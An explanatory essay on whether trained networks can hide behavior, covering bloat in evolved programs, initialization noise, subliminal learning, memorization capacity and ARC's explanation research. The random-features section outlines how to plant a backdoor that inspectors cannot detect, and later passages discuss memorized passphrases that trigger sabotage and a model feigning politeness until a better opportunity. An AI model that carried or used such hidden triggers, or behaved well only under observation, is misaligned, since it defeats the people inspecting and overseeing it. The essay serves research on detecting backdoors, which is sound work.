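*Fitness Causes Bloat* (Langdon and Poli, 1997) argues that programs grow because any solution has many more long versions than short ones. For example, x can also be written as "x AND x" or "x OR (x AND y)". Once a search has found a good solution, it mostly finds others that are equally good, so it moves randomly among them and drifts toward the long ones. Langdon and Poli compared runs with and without selection and found that selection caused the growth.

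A rival theory is that dead code protects working code. Crossover does no harm when it lands in a useless branch, so programs with many useless branches have more children that work. *The Evolution of Size and Shape* (Langdon, Poli and two colleagues, 1999) tested this theory and found it incomplete, but Langdon's later data suggest that it is partly right. In a typical run, 6,695 children did worse than their parents, and 90% of them had inherited the top of their tree from a parent of below-average size.

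Another theory is that crossover keeps producing tiny programs that can't solve the task, so selection removes them and the average size goes up. Researchers haven't agreed on a single explanation. Bloat doesn't require a bias toward adding code, since *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) reports steady growth even when random changes were equally likely to add and remove instructions.

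The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for size. If f is a program's fitness and ℓ its length, selection uses

f − cℓ

instead of f. If c is too small, programs still bloat, and if it is too large, they become tiny and useless. One method recalculates c in each generation as Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ). The covariance between length and penalized fitness is then Cov(ℓ, f) − c Var(ℓ) = 0, so selection no longer favors longer programs and the average size stays roughly constant. Size penalties have a cost, however. *EvoSpeak* (2025) notes that strong ones can make the population less diverse and discard useful pieces of code too early.

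Bloat is a problem for the argument from simplicity, which relies on the claim that ordinary training doesn't reward the extra structure obfuscation needs. The dead code in Langdon's trees didn't improve their scores either, but it made up nearly all of each tree. Langdon and Poli's counting argument resembles the volume hypothesis about networks, but instead of simple functions it favors long implementations of whatever function the search has found. Both are consistent with a simple function that has a cluttered implementation.

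A network can't bloat in quite this way, because its number of weights is fixed before training. Bloat is also much easier to deal with than obfuscation. Langdon's software could detect dead branches automatically by checking all 64 possible inputs to his task. That check would be infeasible with 256 input bits.

### Clutter in genomes

The human genome has about three billion letters of DNA, and only 1% to 2% of them encode proteins. In 2012 ENCODE, a large project to catalog what the rest does, announced that it had assigned biochemical functions to about 80% of the genome. It counted a stretch of DNA as functional if, for example, cells copied it into RNA or a protein attached to it. Critics such as the biologist Dan Graur replied that such activity may not affect the organism, and that only what natural selection maintains should count as a function. Critics also pointed out that an onion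 has about five times as much DNA as a human.

Comparing species gives a much lower figure. When mutations in a stretch of DNA are harmful, selection removes them, so the stretch changes unusually slowly over millions of years. By most estimates, about 5% to 15% of the human genome shows this pattern.

Biologists also remove pieces of DNA to see what happens, though a piece that seems useless in one test may matter in another. In 2004, researchers deleted two long stretches without genes from mice, more than two million letters in total, and the mice seemed normal. Yeast growing on rich laboratory food can survive the loss of any one of roughly four in five of its genes. But nearly all of these deletions affected growth under some other condition, such as exposure to a particular chemical.

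### When evolution produces order

Evolution can also strongly favor simple results. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) simulated square tiles that stick together, much as proteins assemble into larger complexes. A string of bits served as the genome and determined which sides stuck to which. Every shape made of exactly 16 tiles was equally fit. Only 17 of the 13,079,255 such shapes look the same after a quarter turn, but those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that evolution ended with.

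Selection treated all these shapes alike, so it can't explain this. Johnston and colleagues propose that a symmetric shape needs fewer instructions, which leaves more of the genome free to vary. More genomes therefore produce that shape, and random mutation finds it more often. The frequencies in the evolutionary runs closely matched those from 100 million random genomes. They also obeyed the same kind of bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues applied to random networks, which falls exponentially with complexity.

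Johnston and colleagues found similar patterns in natural molecules. About three million structures are possible for RNA molecules of 30 letters, but a database of natural ones contained only 17,603, which tended to be among the more compressible. The researchers caution that the bias may be weak for traits that many genes affect. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports a similar bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, which are computer-drawn creatures that evolve, but predicts that clear evidence will be harder to find in the development of real organisms.

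This preference applies to the shapes, not to the genomes that encode them. Simple shapes are common because much of their genome can contain anything. Johnston and colleagues measured a shape's complexity by looking for the shortest set of rules that produced it, after discarding redundant information. Their results therefore support the view that blind search finds simple functions, but not that it finds tidy implementations.

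An implementation is easier to read if it is *modular*, meaning it divides into parts that people can study separately. Kashtan and Alon reported in 2005 that modular circuits can evolve when the goal keeps switching between tasks that share subproblems. For example, the goal might alternate between "x differs from y AND z differs from w" and the same statement with OR. Both versions need the same two comparisons, so a circuit that keeps the comparisons separate can adapt by changing only how it combines them. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reproduces the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically, and suggests why evolution can be much faster under such changing goals than under a fixed one.

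Changing goals don't always increase modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated gene networks with alternating targets and found no increase at any setting, even when only half of the genes took part in the contest. Penalizing connections can also produce modularity. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an experiment in which Clune and colleagues evolved small neural networks to recognize patterns on the two sides of an eight-pixel "retina". Selecting for performance alone produced networks that weren't modular, although the task splits naturally into left and right. Adding pressure for fewer connections produced modular networks.

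Even without such a penalty, the image-drawing networks that Kumar and colleagues studied had tidier internals when they evolved gradually than when they were trained by gradient descent. Language models might also benefit from something like Kashtan's changing goals, because the tasks in their training text share sub-problems such as grammar. None of these simulations tested whether they do.

### Solutions that happen to work

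A blind search sometimes misses a simple design. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created Mathematica, looks for the simplest systems that can learn. One is a grid of black and white cells. At each position, one of two fixed rules sets the cell's color based on the three nearest cells in the row above. Learning means choosing which rule to use at each position.

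In one test, the pattern that grows from a single black cell had to die out after exactly 50 steps. Wolfram's program changed one choice at a time at random and kept each change unless it made the result worse. It easily found solutions, which differed from run to run. A few were simple, but most seemed to be complicated patterns that happened to stop at the right time. Wolfram could construct a simple solution by using the second rule at a single well-chosen position, but random mutation normally didn't find it. He also evolved grids to compute a mathematical function, which took 50,000 mutations in his example, and again saw no identifiable mechanism.

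Wolfram concludes that machine learning picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results, and that people therefore can't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does. He bases this on *computational irreducibility*, the idea that you can't predict what many systems will do much faster than by running them.

The experiments show that a blind search can find a messy solution even when a clean one exists. They are weaker evidence that the messy solutions have no explanation, because Wolfram mostly judged this by looking at pictures of the grids. Nanda and colleagues' addition network also seemed to have no clear method until they analyzed it in terms of frequencies. Even if a grid is irreducible, it isn't necessarily cryptographically obfuscated. Wolfram expects that people can predict limited parts of an irreducible system's behavior without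 running every step, and he doesn't prove that any particular grid resists every efficient method of analysis.

### What carries over to gradient descent

Blind searches often produce designs that are hard to read, so the lack of a designer is a poor reason to expect readable networks. But these designs were hard to read because of clutter, unfamiliar mechanisms and unmodeled physics, not because of anything like a secret key. Researchers made progress by holding cells constant, deleting genes and removing dead branches. Such interventions are easier on a neural network, since researchers can copy it exactly, record every internal value and undo any change.

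However, interventions reveal only the functions that someone tests for. Thompson identified the 32 cells that mattered for two tones, but a cell he dismissed might have mattered for some other input. Similarly, someone who removed a backdoor from a network and tested it only on ordinary inputs would mistake the backdoor for dead code.

Gradient descent also differs from mutation and selection in ways that could affect which designs it finds. Thompson's search ran about 250,000 tests, and each produced a single score for a whole circuit. Gradient descent gets a separate signal for every weight at each step, so it can adjust billions of weights at once, but only when small changes have measurable effects. Mutation can produce by chance a mechanism that works only when all its pieces are in place, if there are few enough pieces. Gradient descent gets little or no guidance toward mechanisms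 of this kind, such as the hash trigger.

Evolution also lets useless structure accumulate, because a mutation with no effect on fitness can survive and later mutations can add to it. Where crossover is common, useless code may even help, because some of the damage from crossover falls on it instead of on working code. Gradient descent has no crossover. A weight that has no effect on the loss has a gradient of zero, so it keeps its random initial value unless weight decay shrinks it.

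## Does the randomness left from initialization hide anything?

A trained network still contains traces of the random numbers it started with. An attacker could hide a backdoor among numbers that everyone expects to look random. Even without an attacker, this leftover randomness might make it harder to work out what the network does.

### How much noise survives

In very wide networks, training can succeed while barely moving any weight. Suppose a network's output is the sum of contributions from n hidden units, each divided by √n. At the start the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so the output is around 1. To change it by 1, training can nudge every contribution in the same direction, so each unit only has to change by about 1/√n of its size. With a million units, that is 0.1%. Theorists call this the *lazy regime*. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler analyzed the limit of infinite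 width in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018).

Training barely changes the weights of a lazy network, so they still look almost exactly like the initial noise, and reading them one by one would reveal very little. The network's behavior is still fairly easy to analyze, because its output depends almost linearly on the weights when the changes are this small. Language models probably aren't lazy, since they learn internal features that random weights lack.

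Weight decay also removes noise. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − 0.00003. After 100,000 steps, decay alone leaves

0.99997^100,000 ≈ e^−3 ≈ 5%

of the initial value. If the learning rate falls steadily to zero during the run, as it does in many training runs, the figure is about 22%.

Training also adds noise. Adam, a common version of gradient descent, scales its updates so that a typical step is about as large as the learning rate, even for a weight whose gradient is pure noise. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, these random steps would scatter the weight around zero with a standard deviation of roughly √(0.0003 / (2 × 0.1)) ≈ 0.04. A weight that started at 0.02 would retain only 0.001 of its initial value, so most of the noise in it would come from the order of the training examples.

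### Recognizing a model by its seed

A model's random starting weights affect its behavior before any training. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave 10,000 sequences of random tokens to an untrained model with 1.2 billion weights. With one set of starting weights, a single token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 was the top prediction for 10.2% of the longest sequences. With another set, a different token was the most common top prediction. The effect was much weaker in a small model with the LLaMA design, where no token was the top prediction for more than 0.1% of sequences.

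Li and colleagues trace the preference to the nonlinear step, which lets positive values through and mostly suppresses negative ones. This pushes the internal states for unrelated inputs in a common direction. Attention then averages over many positions, which cancels the differences between inputs but keeps what they share. In a simplified model, the similarity between unrelated inputs (where 1 means the same direction) was 0.31 after one layer and 0.98 after averaging.

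A faint trace of the random initialization survives training. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens, with the same data in the same order. To test whether a trained model came from a particular set of starting weights, they gave the trained model and the untrained one the same random inputs, picked the outputs that both scored lowest on average, and checked whether the two models tended to rank the inputs similarly on those outputs. Every trained model matched its own starting weights (p < 0.01) and no other seed's.

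The correlations were tiny, around 0.006. For Kendall's tau, the measure the test uses, this means that the two versions agree about which of two inputs scores higher 50.3% of the time, instead of the 50% expected by chance. The test needs the original weights, or another model descended from them, for comparison, so it can confirm a suspected seed but can't recover the seed from the trained weights alone.

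Longer training may erase some differences. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could tell models apart by their text, even when they differed only in a seed that set both the starting weights and the data order. It also reports that models became more alike when trained on a trillion tokens instead of 100 billion. Tong and colleagues, by contrast, saw the correlation level off above the random baseline. In either case, the remaining trace is a slight statistical bias spread over many outputs, which is very different from a hidden behavior activated by a trigger.

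### Traits that pass between copies

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*, which appears when one model is trained on another's output. In a typical experiment, a "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues lists of numbers. Researchers discard anything that isn't a number, then train a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy becomes more likely to name cats when asked for its favorite animal.

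A short calculation shows why a common starting point could matter. Let the student's weights be w and the teacher's w + Δ, with Δ small. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in the outputs on the training prompts for a small change in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ, and the overlap of this step with Δ is

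Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The step therefore can't move the student away from the teacher, even if the prompts have nothing to do with the trait. A student with unrelated starting weights has a different J, so imitating the outputs may not bring its weights closer to the teacher's.

The effect is fragile, however. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) studied it in open models trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights. The effect was strongest when the add-on's rank, which controls its size, was intermediate, and it disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the opening instructions used in training. One model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and up to 50.4% afterwards, but only about 13% without those instructions.

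Nief and colleagues also describe earlier work that eliminated the effect by ignoring the tokens that teacher and student would predict differently. The signal isn't cryptographic just because a reader might not see it in the numbers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that similar traits partly share the signal, especially early in training.

The models in these language-model experiments all start from the same fully trained model. The experiments are good evidence that copies of a model share details that people don't notice in its outputs, but weak evidence that anything important is hidden in the noise left from random initialization.

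### Random weights as cover

Someone who controls the random numbers can hide far more. The second construction of Goldwasser and colleagues uses a *random-features* model, which draws its first layer at random, never changes it, and trains only the layer after it. Each feature of an input x has the form

cos(2π(g · x + b)),

where g is a random vector and b a random shift. The model adds up the features with learned weights, and the sign of the sum is its answer. An honest supplier draws every g from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The attacker does the following:

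1. Pick a secret vector s.
2. Draw each g so that it looks Gaussian, but g · s is very close to a whole number plus one half.
3. Train the second layer honestly, on honest data.
4. To flip the model's answer on an input x, submit x + s instead.

Adding s shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign, so the whole sum changes sign whatever weights the second layer has learned.

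The attacker's vectors lie in thin parallel sheets that are visible only along the direction of s, while honest vectors form a smooth cloud. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that nobody can efficiently detect the sheets, which is known as the hardness of *continuous learning with errors*. This assumption is related to the learning-with-errors assumption behind indistinguishability obfuscation, but uses continuous random numbers instead of integers. If the assumption holds, even a bank that reads every weight can't tell the backdoored model from an honest one. The honest model is an ordinary random-features model, so the two look alike without any obfuscation.

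Random weights can hide a pattern like this well, but someone has to choose the pattern, because chance would essentially never produce it. Suppose inputs have 100 coordinates, the model has 1,000 features, and each g · s has a one-in-ten chance of being close enough to a half. For a given s, the probability that all 1,000 are close enough is 10^−1000. Even if the attacker could choose among 10^250 distinguishable vectors s, the chance that any of them would work is at most 10^−750.

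The construction also depends on the first layer staying fixed. Ordinary training adjusts every layer and would shift each g differently, which would tend to spoil the alignment. An attacker who tampered with a language model's starting weights would need a pattern that survived these shifts.

Nobody has to plant Bogdanov and colleagues' hidden pairs of inputs, but if no efficient method can find such a pair, an attacker who didn't plant one can't find one. An ordinary user is also very unlikely to find one by accident.

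### Separating structure from noise

Honest noise makes the weights of a network hard to compress, which might seem to make them hard to explain. But an explanation doesn't have to account for every random digit. *Sophistication* is a measure of complexity that ignores the noise. Informally, the sophistication of an object x is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set S such that

- x belongs to S, and
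- the bits needed to pick x out of S look random.

A million tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time produce a sequence whose Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it exactly, is about 881,000 bits. But the sequence is a typical member of the set of all million-toss sequences with the same number of heads, and a very short program can specify that set, so the sequence's sophistication is tiny.

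Storing the weights of an untrained network with a trillion weights would take a vast file, but "independent draws from this Gaussian distribution" covers everything important about them. ARC hopes to describe trained networks similarly, as typical members of a more complicated set, so that methods designed for typical cases would work on them.

A time limit changes sophistication, just as it changes Kolmogorov complexity. With unlimited time, an inspector could find the sheets in the attacker's random features and count the secret vector as structure. An efficient inspector can't tell these features from honest ones, so she counts them as ordinary noise. Sophistication with a time limit doesn't solve the problem of planted backdoors, but it suggests that noise nobody has tampered with may be harmless to an explanation.

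### Predicting a random network without running it

ARC has tested this on untrained networks. Its method, *cumulant propagation*, uses only a network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs. ARC again compares the estimate with random sampling.

Cumulants are numbers that summarize a probability distribution. The first is the mean, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure relationships among three or more quantities that the lower orders miss. For a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero. The method works as follows:

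1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. For independent standard Gaussian inputs, each variance is 1 and everything else is 0.
2. At each layer of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer.
3. At each nonlinear step, approximate the step with polynomials and use them to estimate the new cumulants, up to some chosen order K.
4. At the end, report the estimated mean of the output.

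For a single ReLU unit with a standard Gaussian input, the mean output is exactly 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. Averaging the output over 10,000 random inputs would typically miss this by about 0.006.

Random weights make the approximation more accurate. In a layer of n units, the covariance between two different units is typically about 1/√n, so the terms the method drops are small. The average squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K as the network gets wider.

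ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) announced an algorithm of this kind, with experiments and a sketch of a proof. In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues) gave a full proof that the method beats sampling by a factor of about n. (An MLP is a plain network in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer.) The theorem covers networks of fixed depth whose nonlinear steps are polynomials, provided the target error is small enough. It holds on average over random weights, so it gives no guarantee for weights that an attacker has picked.

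The experiments used ReLU networks with up to 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, though the theory predicts that it would do better than sampling in wider networks.

The method was especially good at estimating rare events. With about as much computation as it takes to run 5,700 random inputs, it estimated the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold. Its typical error was under 30% even for events with a probability of around one in 570,000, which 5,700 random inputs would almost always miss. This is encouraging for people worried about rare misbehavior, although a trigger protected by a 128-bit secret is rarer by more than thirty orders of magnitude.

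Randomness left from initialization doesn't necessarily block analysis, and in wide random MLPs it helps. This may not hold for every architecture. ARC expects random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, to be much harder to analyze, because interesting structure is far more likely to arise in them by chance. A language model also reuses its weights for each token it generates, so results about random MLPs may not apply even to an untrained one.

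### Noise mixed with what training has learned

Training can remove the property that makes random networks easy to analyze. For example, if X and Y are independent fair coin flips, each worth 1 or −1, and Z = XY, then all three have mean 0 and every pair is uncorrelated, but XYZ always equals 1. A method that tracks only means and covariances would treat the three as independent and estimate the average of XYZ as 0. With random weights, such three-way relationships are usually weak and tend to cancel, but training can select weights that make them add up.

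This is already a problem when only the second of two layers is trained. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work there, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. Its alternative method records certain facts about the learned function during training and uses them to write the answer as an infinite sum. In 2025, ARC could approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input, but it was still looking for an efficient way to handle less extreme cases.

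Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent, perhaps because the guarantees no longer apply once the network is partly trained. They suggest treating trained weights as a structured part selected by training plus a random part, but leave this for future work. They think finding the structured part will probably require access to the training process.

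Subtracting the initial weights wouldn't be enough to separate what a network learned from the randomness left from initialization. It would leave the noise that training added, and it could also remove something the network needs. In a random-features model, for example, training changes only the second layer, and those learned weights mean nothing without the random features they multiply.

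## Could a behavior hide among memorized facts?

Language models store birthdays, capital cities, lines of poetry and code. No short program generates everyone's birthday, so a model that has memorized many of them can't be simple, even if training is biased toward simple functions. A harmful behavior might be hard to notice among everything else in the weights.

### How much can a model memorize?

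To measure how much a model memorizes, researchers train it on invented data whose information content they know exactly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people, gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and turned these details into short biographies. Each person's details contain about 48 bits, including 16 for the birth date. They trained models of many sizes on the biographies, then used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

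When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per weight, almost regardless of their size and design. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that, at 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Rounding each weight to 8 bits lost none of this knowledge, so the models were using about a quarter of the space that 8-bit weights provide.

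The rest of the training text also affects what a model stores. In one test where seven-eighths of the text was junk, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk, although each useful fact still appeared 100 times. When a special marker was put in front of the useful passages, they stored half as much.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used data with no meaning at all. Each training example was a sequence of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Nothing about one sequence helps to predict another, so a model can do better than chance only by memorizing. The researchers measured

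bits memorized = bits in the data − bits needed to encode the data with the model's help.

As they added sequences, this number rose, then leveled off. A model with 6.86 million weights leveled off at about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 sequences. The average across models was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Morris and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best way to use the weights.

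*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. The true range may be wider, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per weight from experiments modeled on those of Morris and colleagues.

Even at the higher figures, a model can memorize only a small part of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that was trained on about 7,000 gigabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorize about 3.6 gigabytes.

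### Hard to notice, but no likelier to arise

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights could hold 3.6 × 10^12 bits. Suppose that it also contains a hidden behavior that takes 10,000 bits to specify, about as much as 1,250 characters of plain text. The behavior then takes up

10,000 / (3.6 × 10^12) ≈ 2.8 × 10^−9

of the model's memory, or about 3 parts in a billion. At 2 bits per weight the answer is 5 parts in a billion, and at 0.78 it is 13, so the choice of estimate hardly matters. The bigger uncertainty is whether the estimates apply at this scale, because the models that Morris and colleagues trained on random sequences had at most about 20 million weights.

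A behavior this small would be very hard to notice. Even if a tool could account for 99.9999% of what the model stores, the remaining millionth would be 3.6 million bits, enough room for 360 such behaviors.

Under a 2^−K prior, adding the 10,000-bit behavior multiplies the network's probability by 2^−10,000, regardless of the network's size. So the behavior doesn't arise easily just because 10,000 bits is a tiny fraction of the trillions a network holds. A larger network may offer more places for the behavior, but even a trillion places would improve the odds by a factor of only about 2^40.

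Memorized facts face the same kind of penalty, but models learn them anyway because they improve predictions on the training data. A birth date takes 16 bits to store. A model that hasn't stored it loses about 16 bits of predictive accuracy each time the date appears, so storing it saves about 16,000 bits over 1,000 appearances. A behavior that never affects the model's output during training saves nothing. If the model's memory is full, the behavior is even a slight disadvantage, because the 10,000 bits it occupies could instead hold the details of about 200 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people.

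The factor of 2^−10,000 has the same weaknesses as the earlier 2^−500. It counts only bits that must take particular values, and gradient descent may penalize each bit much less than the factor implies. Memorized content could also reduce the number of bits that a behavior adds, just as a network that already computed hashes would need few more for a hash trigger. If a model has learned to write malicious code from examples in its training text, adding the behavior might take hundreds of bits instead of thousands. A trillion memorized birthdays would not have the same effect, because the content has to be relevant to the behavior.

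Memorizing a harmful behavior can also directly reduce training loss. Suppose a web page, copied thousands of times across the training text, shows a passphrase followed by instructions for sabotage. A model could memorize this pair as it would a person's name and birthday. Ordinary testing would probably never find the passphrase, but the behavior wouldn't be cryptographically obfuscated, because anyone with the training text could search it for the passphrase.

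### Can researchers separate memory from computation?

If inspectors could set the memorized facts aside, they would have much less to search. Morris and colleagues do this for individual texts by comparing a model with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on far more data. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 1/1,024 and the model under test gives it 1/4, encoding the passage takes 10 bits with the first and 2 with the second. The 8-bit difference counts as memorized. Anything that both models predict equally well counts as general knowledge, so a sum that any competent model could work out does not count as memorized.

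On real text, models memorized individual passages until their memory was full, then relied more on general patterns. Morris and colleagues predict that for models trained on 100 or more tokens per weight, which includes all current language models, nobody can tell from the loss whether an average passage was in the training data. Checking the loss this way also requires the inspector to supply the passage, so it can't reveal a trigger the inspector doesn't already have.

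Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked in the weights for the boundary between memorization and shared skills. They used *curvature*, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. A memorized passage depends on precise weights, so its own loss rises sharply in certain directions, but those directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for the rest. Its average is 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage averages 1. Directions used for memorization therefore have low curvature when averaged over a lot of text, and directions used for shared skills have high curvature.

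The method works on one weight matrix W at a time:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens. Record the activity a that enters the matrix and the gradient g at its output.
2. Average the products aaᵀ and ggᵀ to get two matrices, A and G. Find their eigenvectors, which are the independent directions along which the activity and the gradients vary.
3. Rewrite W as a sum of pieces, each pairing one direction from G with one from A. Score each piece by multiplying the two eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the gradients and the activity vary along those directions. The score approximates the average curvature.
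4. Keep the highest-scoring pieces until they make up 60% of the total score, and delete the rest.

Merullo and colleagues applied this to three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. The edit reduced the share of memorized passages that the model could complete word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, the edited model completed 16.1%, compared with 60% after an older method that has to be trained on examples of what the model should forget.

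The separation is far from clean, as the scores on other tasks show:

| Task | Share of original performance after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit reduced recall of rare facts more than recall of common ones. Accuracy on who runs a given company fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest city in each country barely changed. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, by about a quarter of a bit per token.

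Memorized text and other text activate the same directions to different degrees. At one layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, and the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. Curvature may not be essential, because a cruder method that uses only the weights did about as well on this model, though it did worse on a smaller one.

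Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed the memorized material completely, and they warn that it may resurface after more training. They also can't say why arithmetic suffers. The model may have memorized the sums, or the flat directions may contain precise mechanisms that few inputs use.

That second possibility matters for hidden behavior because a dormant backdoor hardly affects the loss on ordinary text. Its average curvature should therefore be close to zero, and this method would probably group it with the memorized facts. Deleting the flat directions might then disable the backdoor, though the model would also lose some arithmetic ability and factual knowledge. But an inspector who kept the model intact and dismissed the flat directions as memorized facts would be ignoring the part most likely to contain the backdoor. Merullo and colleagues didn't test any backdoors.

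Curvature is also more useful for describing a whole model than for identifying single items. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how the loss of image generators curves as the input changes. A gap between the curvature on training images and on new images shows when a generator starts to memorize, but the curvature at a single image doesn't show how many copies of that image were in the training data.

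### Which facts need no explanation?

ARC faces a version of the same problem, because some of a network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raised this in a 2025 series of posts that ARC recommends. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" for reasons that lie in American politics. Nothing in the weights explains those reasons, so an explanation of GPT-2 has to accept the pairing as a brute fact about the training data.

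Matolcsi asks what stops someone from treating "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" the same way, since it is also a regularity in the data. An explanation that assumes this regularity is useless for detecting a model that behaves nicely only during training.

Requiring a deeper explanation for everything doesn't work either. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search required to connect these facts would have to rediscover Newton's theory, and might run out of computing time before it reached anything related to deception. At the time, ARC hoped to find a scoring rule that would direct the search to the right questions, but Matolcsi doubted that such a rule was possible. Another ARC researcher agreed that no realistic application can avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about learns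 from real-world data.

In 2026, someone who had just returned to ARC posted a reply. The writer is apparently Christiano, ARC's executive director, whose *Returning to ARC* draws almost the same distinction, between "learning about the environment" and "testing computational machinery". The reply makes two main points.

ARC now accepts brute facts, meaning facts left unexplained, only about the outside world and not about computation. It once considered treating "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact about a chess-playing network. Now it wants to derive from the weights how much less often the network wins after losing its queen.

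The second is that no sharp line is necessary, because a preference for simple facts would admit "Obama follows Barack" and exclude "This model always behaves nicely." The fact about Obama takes up a tiny part of a model, while the claim about behavior is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it in full means specifying the model. No sensible learner would assume that the training data came from a process that threw out every example on which this particular model would misbehave. That is possible in principle, but the hypothesis is too complicated. ARC wants a huge collection of simple facts about the world, from which it can derive the model's performance.

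If each name is one token from a vocabulary of 50,000, "Obama follows Barack" takes about 31 bits to describe, while a full description of a trillion-weight model could take trillions. With a difference that large, even a very weak preference for short descriptions would be enough to favor the first kind of fact over the second. ARC can also build this preference into its own method, so the reply doesn't depend on how strongly gradient descent favors simplicity.

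But the length of "this model always behaves nicely" depends on what the explanation can refer to. Anyone explaining a network already has its weights, and can refer to "this model" in a few bits. The statement is long only if the explanation must state facts about the world without mentioning the network. That rule is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from a preference for simplicity.

Some short facts also come close to the one that worried Matolcsi. "Assistants in the training text answer politely" is simple and true, and it doesn't mention the model. An explanation can safely assume this fact, because it explains why polite answers get a low loss but not why this model gives them. The model might be polite because it is honest or because it is waiting for a better opportunity, and we can tell which only from the weights. So the reply depends mostly on the ban on brute facts about computation,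 while the preference for simplicity mainly keeps people from hiding the model's behavior in the description of the world.

The memorized passphrase is a harder case because it is as simple as "Obama follows Barack". ARC's method would correctly accept it as a brute fact about the training data. It could still be detected, because ARC plans to combine its analysis of the network with a description of the inputs to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. The passphrase would be one entry in a list far too long for a person to read, but an algorithm could still work out what happens when someone types it. It is uncertain whether the estimate would reflect something so rare.

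If nothing in the training data would produce the hidden behavior, ARC can't list it as a fact about the world and has to find it by explaining the computation. The reply gives no new reason to think ARC can do this. It says ARC could test the separation of facts from computation fairly quickly, but only after it can explain networks in purely computational settings, which involve no facts about the outside world. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano lists this separation among ARC's most ambitious goals, which he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving before AI systems make its researchers obsolete.

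## Does the training history always yield an explanation?

ARC hopes to find hidden behavior by explaining how a network computes its outputs. This only works if an explanation exists and can be found in a reasonable time. Cryptography shows that the finished weights may not be enough to find it, but the training history may reveal information that is hidden in the weights.

### Coincidences and reasons

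Mathematicians widely believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, though nobody has proved it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers explains this belief by arguing that there is no sign of any reason for some digits to appear more often than others, and without a reason it would be an outrageous coincidence if they did. He generalized this into a *no-coincidence principle*: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

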